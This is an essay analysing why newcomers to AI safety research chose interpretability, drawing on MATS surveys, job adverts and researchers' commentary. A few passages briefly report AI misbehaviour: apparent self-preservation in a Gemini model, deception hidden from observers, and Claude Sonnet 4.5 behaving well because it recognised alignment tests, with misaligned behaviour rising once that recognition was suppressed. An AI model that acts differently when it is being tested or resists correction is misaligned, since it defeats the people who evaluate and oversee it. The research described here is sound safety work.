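The benefits could be real but hard to trace. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, influenced how many people think about neural networks, which may have helped some of them build better models. One participant compared his influence to that of a good linear algebra textbook. But a lab has less reason to pay for such diffuse benefits, especially if its competitors can read the same papers. The same participant answered that successful companies often make investments that take years to pay off.

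Labs have other reasons to fund safety research. It can improve their reputation with employees, potential recruits and the public, and may help them comply with regulation or avoid it. The recruitment sceptic guessed that direct commercial value accounted for less than half of labs' funding for teams working on AI takeover risk.

Investors have since shown interest in interpretability's commercial potential. Goodfire had raised $50 million by September 2025, but by then interpretability's share of MATS fellows had fallen well below its peak. In any case, commercial interest would affect most newcomers only indirectly, by creating more jobs or paying for more mentors.

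### How many people moved into capabilities work?

In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. MATS originally reported five people, or 7%, but later cut the list to three because two had not finished the program in time to count. Two of the remaining three had replied too late to be included in the survey's statistics. Some alumni on labs' safety teams selected both alignment and capabilities, so even these three may not all have left safety research.

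The true share of alumni in capabilities work could be several times higher, because about 85 alumni didn't answer. If a tenth of those 85 had moved into capabilities work, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. In the more recent MATS figure, 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, which leaves at most 20% for capabilities work, unrelated academic research, unemployment and everything else.

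These figures suggest that most fellows did not use MATS as a quick route into capabilities work. They don't show whether interpretability fellows were more likely than others to leave, because MATS didn't break down the results by research area. They also don't rule out the insurance motive, since fellows could have valued having a fallback without ever needing it.

The 2024 survey was also too early to record moves that take longer. Some respondents had finished MATS less than a year earlier, and the earliest cohort only about two years earlier. Someone who joined a lab's interpretability team in 2023 and transferred to a product team in 2026 would have counted as staying in alignment research.

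## What jobs does interpretability experience lead to?

People with interpretability experience find research jobs at frontier labs, the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits and a few well-funded startups. The same employers also hire for evals, control and security, often in larger numbers. Most want applicants who have done more than one short project. Newcomers also face competition from the many other people who gained the same experience in training programs.

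### Employers and openings in 2026

Anthropic's *Join our team* page advertised for a research engineer and a research scientist in interpretability. It also had two adverts for alignment science and three for the Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities such as hacking. Interpretability made up two of these seven research adverts. Including jobs in preventing misuse of Claude brings the total to about 32, though many of the added jobs were for analysts, policy staff and software engineers.

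One advert can lead to several hires, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of jobs. In April 2026 Anthropic was expanding its interpretability team of engineers and scientists but had no management posts open, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026). Two years earlier, the team had considered managers its most important hire because it couldn't grow without them. It may since have hired enough managers to take on more researchers.

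Google DeepMind hires for interpretability together with its other safety work. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications in every area of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team. They expected the team to put more of its effort into control and into making current Gemini models better aligned.

Interpretability is still one of the team's main areas, but the work has changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the interpretability researchers tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. These researchers have since helped put probes into production to catch misuse of Gemini. They also investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model meant harm. In one case, they traced apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.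 Newcomers who have only trained sparse autoencoders now have less relevant experience for this team than they would have had in 2024.

Some interpretability teams are very small. When Google DeepMind advertised for an applied interpretability researcher in 2025, the new team was to consist of that person and Arthur Conmy.

In March 2026, OpenAI was looking for someone to plan and carry out mechanistic interpretability research (*Researcher, Interpretability*, 2026). Another copy of the advert, OpenAI's *Researcher*, listed a salary of $380,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants needed experience with large-scale AI systems and at least two years of research engineering, so a recent graduate with one three-month project would not have qualified.

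OpenAI also had openings in related areas. Its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* role was for work on supervising and correcting AI agents, and its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role was for research on whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

At the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), interpretability experience is one of several ways to qualify for a job on the Model Transparency team, which studies why models are becoming harder to oversee, for example because they recognise when they are in a test. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert includes probes and sparse autoencoders among the team's methods, along with red teaming and AI agents that audit other models. According to a copy on the job site Jobijoba, the team wanted people with experience in interpretability, evals or language model research more broadly. The pay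 was £65,000 to £145,000.

UK AISI also had adverts open until the end of September for its *Control Red Team* and *Misuse Red Team*. These roles are closer to security work.

### Startups and nonprofits

The interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The investors included Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). The round was three times the size of Goodfire's $50 million Series A, in which Anthropic invested (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*).

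It is hard to estimate how many jobs this money will fund. If Goodfire spent half of it on staff who each cost $500,000 a year, it could employ 50 people for three years. That would be a lot for a specialism whose ten main organisations had about 122 staff in total in 2025. But a company that sells products also needs engineers and salespeople, so many of the 50 might not do research.

Founders can also find plenty of funding, especially for companies in interpretability and security, according to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. These include Timaeus and Simplex, which work on interpretability, and Apollo Research, which works mainly on evals. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

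Founders create jobs for other newcomers, but a first interpretability project rarely teaches the skills a founder needs. Founders have to choose a research direction, raise money and manage people, whereas a fellow usually works on a question that a mentor helped choose.

### What happened to former fellows?

In August 2025, Neel Nanda counted seven former fellows doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two leading research teams at the UK institute. These nine were 18% of the 50 junior researchers he had mentored by then.

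The nine people counted in the 18% don't include those who joined startups, nonprofits or universities, or who work on other subjects at a lab, so the figure isn't a success rate. The total of 50 may also include the eight fellows who were still in the program that summer. If so, excluding them would raise the share to 21%.

Nanda published these figures to attract applicants, so he had good reason to mention the most impressive jobs. He didn't report what the other 41 people were doing. Some of the nine might also have found similar work without him. His past fellows include professors, startup founders and researchers who already had several interpretability papers when they joined, such as Conmy, one of the seven at frontier labs.

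A fairer test would compare Nanda's fellows with people who finished the five-week online phase and narrowly missed a place. Both groups would have been interested in interpretability and good enough to pass the first round. If the fellows were much more likely to get interpretability jobs two years later, the 12 weeks of research and Nanda's support would be a likely reason.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors assessed 56 fellows from every subject, not only interpretability. They thought 23 (41%) could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one, and that nine could found a research organisation. These forecasts may have been too optimistic, since mentors tended to rate fellows' skills more highly than the fellows did.

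More recently, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, down from about 80% of those who finished before 2025. The later figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the job market got worse. Neither figure shows whether interpretability fellows did better than others.

The MATS selection analysis covers a 2025 survey of alumni, but it isn't reliable enough to settle the question. It has no named author or publisher. It probably came from someone working for MATS, because its writer had access to the program's application and survey records and made recommendations for the next cohort.

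Its employment figures look wrong. The table implies that 81% of 106 respondents worked at a frontier lab, including all 18 from the most recent group. The share working at AI safety organisations is at least 83% in every cohort in the table, but 50 to 80% or more in the written summary.

The summary also conflicts with the table on how MATS helped. According to the summary, alumni mentioned skills less often than professional connections or a stronger résumé. In the table, however, more people credited better research or technical skills (32) than a stronger résumé (30), connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21).

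### How employers choose

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the kinds of people the field needed. It described three types of researcher. Connectors develop new research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing direction, and Amplifiers manage people and projects.

Safety teams at frontier labs had more experiments in mind than they could run, so they most wanted experienced Iterators. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Funders of independent research also preferred proposals within a few established directions to many new ideas.

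This demand suited newcomers to interpretability, who could practise running short experiments on problems that other people had already identified. But someone who had worked on evals or control could also be a good Iterator. One contributor to the MATS study guessed that fellows in evals, demonstrations, scalable oversight and control could become strong research engineers, and didn't mention interpretability fellows.

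Interpretability teams need research engineers too. In response to the study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team's 2024 paper on finding features in a large Claude model, would have been impossible without engineers who could solve very hard problems. Strong engineering skills would have made an applicant more useful to that project than good interpretability ideas.

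When MATS Research repeated the exercise with 23 people in late 2025, the main constraint at technical organisations was a shortage of people who could supervise juniors. A team with money for five more researchers might have nobody to guide them, so it would reject promising beginners and hire only people who could work with little help. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts.

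Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the same problem around January 2026 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one person there had 18 direct reports. Teams like this want people who can soon manage others. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and the need to hire but found very few good enough applicants.

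Employers rely heavily on people they trust because a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. Employers learn more from having worked with a candidate, or from a known researcher's recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or publications. Some employers wanted MATS mentors to complete a standard assessment of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references are positive about almost everyone.

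This gives Nanda's fellows an advantage because he is so well known in the field. But the advantage comes from the mentor, and someone supervised by a well-known control researcher would have much the same one. Researchers on DeepMind's safety team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work on several subjects in two years. Farquhar and Shah report that many of the people they advised now work full time in safety, at DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK institute and elsewhere.

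Employers still accept people from varied backgrounds. In an undated call for applicants, Anthropic said most of its interpretability team had come from other fields, such as physics, biology and software engineering. Farquhar and Shah were also open to different types of people, and some of their roles depended more on engineering than on research experience.

Labs also have safety jobs that outside fellows are unlikely to get. Once researchers have shown that a safety method works, engineers have to build it into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly give this work to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems.

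### What is a beginner's paper worth now?

A first interpretability paper used to be good evidence that its author could write code, run experiments and finish a project. AI agents can now do much of this work, so the paper is weaker evidence of those skills.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are strong enough to hire. Suppose also that before AI agents, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of the others could produce a paper. Then 80 strong applicants and 180 others would have one, so an employer who picked at random from the applicants with papers would choose a strong one 31% of the time.

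If agents raised these shares to 90% and 60%, 90 strong applicants and 540 others would have papers, and the employer's chance of picking a strong applicant from this group would fall to 14%. The papers might be as good as before, or better, but they would be less useful for deciding whom to hire.

Even in early 2024, a good paper often wasn't enough to get a job on a lab's safety team. Mentors thought 43 MATS fellows could publish at a top conference, but no more than 23 of those fellows were also thought able to get an offer from such a team.

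Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to run experiments. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that their way of working had completely changed in three years. Experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite it later.

All engineering interviews for DeepMind's safety team now allow coding agents, and Farquhar and Shah expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. A newcomer who learned interpretability by writing every line of code may understand the methods well but still do badly in these interviews.

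Forecasts differ on which skills will replace fast experimentation. Most technical organisations in the late-2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine research. But Kidd expected demand to shift towards Amplifiers in the next year or two. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about future needs, and MATS didn't systematically check how accurate their predictions were.

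A beginner's paper can still help a candidate. Kidd thinks candidates need some finished work with their name on it, even though that alone won't get them hired. The project also gives a mentor months to see how the fellow chooses questions and reacts to bad results, so the mentor can write a much more informative reference. Even a good paper doesn't lead to such a reference if the fellow wrote it alone.

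Interpretability might suit this kind of assessment fairly well. Explanations of a model's behaviour are easy to get wrong, so a fellow has many chances to show careful judgement by finding flaws in an agent's results. But a mentor can only report this if the fellow did the checking, and a finished paper may not show who did.

### How crowding could cancel the advantage

The chance that someone with interpretability experience will get an interpretability job depends partly on how many jobs there are and partly on how many qualified people apply.

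Suppose employers fill 40 interpretability jobs and 20 control jobs in a year. If 200 qualified people want the interpretability jobs and 50 want the control jobs, the chance of getting one is 20% in interpretability and 40% in control. A newcomer who only wanted a job should therefore choose control, even though interpretability has twice as many jobs.

If enough newcomers noticed this and switched, the chances would even out. With about 167 applicants for interpretability and 83 for control, both groups would have a 24% chance of getting a job. A large share of newcomers could therefore be in interpretability because it has many jobs, even if choosing it doesn't improve their chances of getting one.

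In practice, the chances of getting a job may not even out between subjects, because people choose a subject long before they apply. Someone who saw interpretability teams hiring in 2023 might have spent a year or more on courses and fellowships before applying. By then, many others could have made the same choice, or the teams could have switched to different methods.

MATS alone now trains enough people to make a crowded job market plausible. If its three yearly cohorts have about 100 fellows each and a fifth of them work on interpretability, MATS produces about 60 people a year with interpretability experience. Dedicated interpretability organisations had 122 staff in total in 2025, so to hire all of these people they would have to grow by about half in the first year and a third in the second. SPAR and universities produce more candidates, though some will want other careers.

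Growth that fast is possible. Besides the growth at Anthropic, Kidd reported that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling each year. But these are examples of fast-growing organisations, and neither figure is specific to an interpretability team.

The shortage of supervisors makes crowding worse for beginners than for experienced researchers. Interviews with people moving into AI safety from other careers, and with organisations that might hire them, found that employers get hundreds of applications for a post and still leave some posts empty for months. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. That job wasn't in research, but Kidd writes that technical teams also get many applicants and few who meet the standard.

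More junior researchers may also add less to a team that already has many of them. After the 2024 interviews, a reader suggested that 100 people working on interpretability would already have found most of the easy results. The contributor to the MATS study replied that each research direction could probably use more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. But they also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators.

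People with interpretability experience can avoid some of the competition by applying for other work. The UK institute's transparency team considers them alongside evals researchers, and their programming skills are useful in some other machine learning jobs. They could also become research managers. Good candidates for that role are hard to find and, according to 80,000 Hours, often don't need to be great researchers. These options make interpretability a safer choice, but people who worked on evals or control have many of them too.

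## Do career incentives explain the choice better than the alternatives?

A simpler explanation, that newcomers found interpretability interesting and could make progress on it, probably accounts for the choice at least as well as career incentives do. The two explanations are hard to separate because a problem on which a beginner can make progress can also lead to a paper. Where their predictions differ, the evidence slightly favours interest. Many newcomers also believed that interpretability would make AI safer, but that alone doesn't explain why they chose it over evals, which experts also found promising.

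### Belief that safety depends on understanding models

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case that safety depends on understanding models in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. An AI system that deceives people would also try to hide the deception from anyone who only watched its behaviour, and he compared testing such a system to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hoped for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years. But he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he wanted many more people to work on interpretability.

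As early evidence, Amodei describes an experiment in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Someone who accepts this argument could choose interpretability without any career motive. But Amodei also says that it is an ideal time to join the field, that much of the work needs little computing, and that Anthropic's interpretability team is hiring. Either the argument or these practical points could have persuaded a reader who followed his advice. The essay appeared more than a year after interpretability's share of MATS fellows peaked, so only earlier versions of the argument could have influenced the fellows who chose it at the peak.

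Other people value interpretability without having a particular use in mind. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised the usual accounts of how the research would reduce risk. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

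A commenter on DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave a more cautious reason. They thought interpretability was one of only two robustly good areas of AI safety, and they couldn't tell whether evals and most governance work helped or harmed. Someone who shares this view might choose interpretability even if they expect evals to have a larger effect.

### Curiosity

David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, defends curiosity as a reason in itself for the research. In a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 interpretability workshop, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he compared the field to astronomy in 1609. Venetian glassmakers were already selling spectacles, and merchants wanted telescopes to spot ships. Galileo pointed his at the sky, with no commercial purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance, because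 for the first time they can take apart a thinking thing other than a human or an animal. He wants them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

Two readers' comments complicate the explanation based on curiosity. One pointed out that Galileo hoped to settle a great debate about the Earth's place in the universe and wasn't idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The other suggested that people have become more curious about thinking because they can now hope for definite answers. If so, curiosity depends partly on how tractable a problem is, and tractable problems are also good for a career.

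Neel Nanda described a similar mixture of motives in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said he finds the problems in interpretability beautiful, gets excited about understanding things, and is strongly motivated by short feedback loops. He also called the field "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technical people find hard to leave alone, and expected it to attract more than its fair share of people for that reason. He didn't mention job prospects among his motives, but he was already running a team at Google DeepMind and had little need to think about them.

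Curious newcomers could also feel that they were serving the field's purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its main aim, scientific understanding, and treats safety as one of the concerns that motivate it.

### Admired researchers and good teaching

Some newcomers may have followed people they admired. The most prominent was Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. While he was at OpenAI, an admirer wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to help others see AGI safety from Olah's perspective. In a comment on DeepMind's post, a critic of interpretability blamed its long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Many readers disagreed, and the critic asked them to mark which part they objected to.

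Clear writing probably mattered too. One participant in the 2024 discussion of interpretability's popularity gave much of the credit to *Distill*, an online machine learning journal known for careful explanations. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability had better teaching material and was easier to get into than newer areas such as control. He wrote some of that material, but readers can judge it for themselves because his tutorials and ARENA's exercises are free online.

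The post that began the 2024 discussion, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, suggests in a footnote that people copy those who are visibly doing well. Interpretability researchers had more money, confidence and new colleagues than people who approached alignment through philosophy and mathematics. Newcomers who imitate successful people may not be comparing job prospects, but good jobs are much of what makes those people look successful.

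### Cleaner and less strange problems

The *Analogy* mainly argues that companies have commercial reasons to encourage interpretability. It compares the field to the space race of the 1960s, which received up to 4.4% of the US federal budget and relied on rocket technology much like that of nuclear missiles. Scientists could believe they were working on a great scientific project while the government funded it for another reason.

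Several commenters thought this explanation was unnecessarily complicated. One argued that interpretability is popular because researchers can define a project clearly, get quick feedback and make progress, while many other directions that might help align very capable AI are miserable to work on. This commenter often argues that more people should work on the miserable problems, so they weren't defending interpretability's popularity.

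Another commenter had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability, and found that it was easier to understand than most alignment research, offered cleaner projects, and seemed less weird to academics and to people who hadn't thought much about alignment. For example, a physics student may find it easier to tell a professor that they study how a neural network stores facts than that they study how to stop a superintelligence from deceiving its makers.

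The *Analogy*'s author later acknowledged that commenters had raised other explanations, including training for ordinary machine learning jobs, but mostly stood by the original claim.

Being less strange is partly a career advantage, because a student whose professor respects the work can expect a better reference. But a student who mainly wanted approval from machine learning researchers could have chosen a less controversial subject. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to objections its author often hears, such as the claim that nobody can interpret neural networks in any meaningful sense.

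Career and intellectual reasons for choosing interpretability tend to occur together. An undated notice for a study group on the post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as tractable, scientifically and mathematically appealing, easy to teach, publishable in regular venues and cheap to start. The organiser then wondered whether it was useless. Each of the listed qualities could appeal to both a careerist and a curious person.

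### How increasing returns differ from career incentives

A field has increasing returns if each added researcher makes the others more productive, for example by writing software or tutorials that everyone can use. Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks and would need six of them to write tools for reading a model's activations. If someone else has already written the tools, the fellow might learn them in one week and have 11 weeks left for research instead of six.

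Better tools help both a fellow who wants a paper and one who wants to make AI safer, so choosing the subject with better tools doesn't show which motive a fellow had.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens as the field grows. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 useful results a year, and the field then doubles to 200 researchers. If the 200 produce 260 results, output per person has risen from 1 to 1.3, and the field has increasing returns. A newcomer could then find the work more productive and still have a worse chance of getting a job, because more people are competing for it. If the 200 produce only 150 results, output per person has fallen to 0.75, but newcomers who wanted good jobs could still have reason to join as long as employers kept hiring.

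There is some evidence of rising productivity, but increasing returns may not be the cause. Nanda told Wiblin that his latest group of MATS fellows was notably more productive than earlier ones. He guessed that language models had become good enough to speed up the fellows' work, particularly by explaining things well to people new to a field.

Comparing interpretability with other subjects would only partly solve this problem. Nanda thinks coding assistants are better at writing prototypes than at working in large, old codebases, so they may help interpretability more than some other research even if shared tools make no difference. Looking at 2022 and 2023, when the assistants were weaker, would be better, but MATS's publication tracker begins only in the winter of 2023–24.

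Sharing a method can also lead many people in the same disappointing direction. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which other groups were also studying. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the autoencoders would do what it had hoped, because it measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations rather than whether they helped with a practical task.

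A later case suggests that this effort was not always worthwhile. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. When researchers used a steering vector to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

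DeepMind also advises researchers to look for new topics because they have more easy discoveries left. This suggests that returns can fall within a popular topic even if shared software makes the whole field more productive.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Career incentives | Newcomers follow jobs and chances to publish, and switch subjects when these change |
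| Belief in the research | Interest rises and falls with how useful people expect the research to be |
| Curiosity | People keep choosing puzzles they enjoy, even when employers want something else |
| Admired researchers and good teaching | Newcomers follow well-known people and clear tutorials into new subjects |
| Cleaner and less strange problems | Other subjects attract more newcomers once they have well-defined projects |
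| Increasing returns | Output per researcher rises as the field grows |

Changes since 2023 make it possible to test some of these, though often more than one explanation predicts the same result.

### Did interest fall when hopes did?

Supporters of interpretability already had doubts at its peak. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023, one researcher thought current work was very far from being useful. Another, who was about to mentor a new group of MATS fellows, broadly agreed that it wasn't yet useful outside interpretability, but thought a direction could still be worth pursuing if it seemed promising and gave researchers feedback from reality. The first researcher also wanted some investment in interpretability, and raised the possibility that it was good practice for better kinds of research.

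Interpretability attracted its largest share of MATS fellows when even a mentor saw little immediate use for it. This counts against the idea that newcomers chose it because it was already making AI safer, but they may have thought it was worth trying even though it was unlikely to succeed.

Hopes for the most ambitious version of interpretability fell further in 2025. In March, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In May, a month after Amodei's optimistic essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that the field had failed to explain AI behaviour because it rested on a flawed assumption. By July, according to Wiblin, Nanda thought his old ambition of fully understanding models was "probably dead". In December, his team described its move towards practical aims.

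Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and then find a task on which they can measure progress. The team still wants some people to pursue complete reverse-engineering, but as one of several lines of research.

Newcomers didn't obviously lose interest after the December announcement. Hundreds of people applied to interpretability streams for summer 2026, the first MATS cohort recruited after it. But there is no comparable figure from before the announcement, and applications to several programs were growing quickly at the time, so interpretability's share could have fallen even with that many applicants.

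The meaning of "interpretability" has also changed, because DeepMind's interpretability team now takes on projects that don't examine a model's internals. Some people who would have counted as evals researchers in 2023 could count as interpretability researchers today.

Nanda's application records could provide a better test. His deadline for the summer 2026 cohort was about three weeks after the announcement, and his selection process had the same structure as the round before. If applications to him grew much more slowly than applications to MATS as a whole, that would suggest the lower hopes discouraged people from applying.

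Belief in interpretability could still explain why newcomers chose it even if interest held steady, because people who believed in it still had reasons to enter the field. Nanda once saw a low chance of an enormous benefit and now sees a high chance of a medium one. He doubted that the expected value of entering the field was much lower than he had thought a few years earlier.

Some researchers did leave because of doubts about usefulness. Daniel Tan moved away from mechanistic interpretability around the end of 2024, partly because it studied individual models while companies were combining models with tools and other software. He felt he was leaving just as the field was about to get really interesting, so concerns about usefulness seem to have outweighed his curiosity.

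He may be unusual. In December 2025, DeepMind's team had the impression that most interpretability researchers still preferred curiosity-driven basic science. The team also admitted a bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques when something simpler would do. If researchers mainly wanted jobs at labs like DeepMind, we would expect more of them to have followed the labs into practical work.

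This is some of the better evidence for curiosity over career incentives, but it is one team's impression of people already in the field. Many of those people work at universities, where a new technique can be easier to publish than a successful use of an old one. The team attributed the preference to "researcher personalities and incentives" and didn't try to separate the two.

### Did newcomers move to evals and control?

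By 2026, the organisations that hired for interpretability also offered many jobs in evals and control. If newcomers mainly follow jobs, these subjects should have become more popular.

There are signs that applicants' interests have shifted away from interpretability. It was the most popular interest among MATS applicants in 2024, but in the final stage for summer 2026, slightly more people applied to evals streams, and to control and oversight streams, than to interpretability streams. These figures are hard to compare, because applicants stated their interests in 2024 but applied to particular streams in 2026, when interpretability had the fewest streams to choose from. The share of MATS fellows in oversight and control has also grown since 2024, but MATS deliberately moved places there, so the growth isn't evidence that applicants' interests changed.

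Newcomers' tastes seem to have changed less. At ARENA, far more people still preferred the interpretability week to the evals week, though some asked for more material on control. Evals had plenty of jobs by then, so career prospects don't easily explain the difference. Better exercises might explain it, and people often enjoy subjects they don't intend to work on.

Even a clear move to evals and control would fit several explanations. Jobs in these subjects became available at about the same time as the software and teaching material improved, and more capable models made both subjects seem more urgent. People who wanted a job, a manageable project or a way to reduce risk would all have had new reasons to switch.

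To separate these motives, a program would need a case in which only one thing changed. For example, if a large employer stopped hiring for interpretability but the mentors, tools and research results stayed the same, a fall in applications would be good evidence for career incentives. If applications fell after a discouraging result, with no change in hiring, that would be evidence that applicants had chosen interpretability because they believed in it.

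### What people say about their motives

The available surveys and interviews mostly asked about things other than why people chose a research area. For *Problems of people new to AI safety*, a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people, most of whom had become interested in the field between 6 and 18 months earlier. Most came from a Slack group on AI alignment, and they knew in advance that the interviews would be about their problems, which probably attracted people who were struggling. The interviewer didn't systematically ask participants why they had chosen their research area.

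Only two of the 14 interviewees had a financially stable job in AI safety. Two people said they didn't know how to earn money from the work and continued only because they already had enough. Career incentives can't have been the main reason those two stayed in the field, though such incentives could still affect which subject someone chooses within it. Getting started was evidently not easy for everyone. One interviewee who was interested in interpretability was unsure how to do useful research, and thought the only people qualified to help worked at a few organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

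*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* used data from several organisations to find out what prevented people from becoming AI safety researchers. Knowing these obstacles does little to explain why people who overcame them chose one subject over another.

The best evidence about belief comes from interviews with 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between October 2023 and February 2024, when interpretability's share at MATS was peaking. One question was "what research direction will reduce existential risk the most?" *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, which summarises the answers, reports that the experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, evals that don't look inside the model, and governance.

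A newcomer who listened to experts therefore had good reason to choose interpretability, but also evals or governance. The experts weren't neutral, since *Big Picture AI Safety* included Nanda and at least one other head of interpretability research.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a larger group of about 125 alignment researchers. The survey covered people who already worked in the field, so it missed newcomers who had tried a subject and left.

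Newcomers' own explanations for their choice would be useful but weak evidence. AI safety programs look for people who want to reduce risk, and MATS discourages applicants who mainly want a credential, so few applicants would admit to that motive. An anonymous survey would reduce the pressure to give the expected answer, but it wouldn't reveal why people chose interpretability if they don't know their own motives or adopted the field's usual arguments only after choosing it.

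People can also give several true reasons without knowing which one mattered most. Nanda listed three: he enjoyed the problems, the feedback loops were short, and the work suited the way he thinks. One of these might have been enough for him to choose interpretability, or he might have needed all three.

A program could learn more by asking applicants to choose between pairs of hypothetical projects. One might be an interpretability project with a famous mentor and a 30% chance of a paper, and the other a control project with an unknown mentor and a 60% chance. Varying these details at random would let the program estimate how much each one affected applicants' choices without asking them to explain themselves. Applicants might still choose what they thought the program wanted to see, so it would need to hide the answers from the people who decide on admission.
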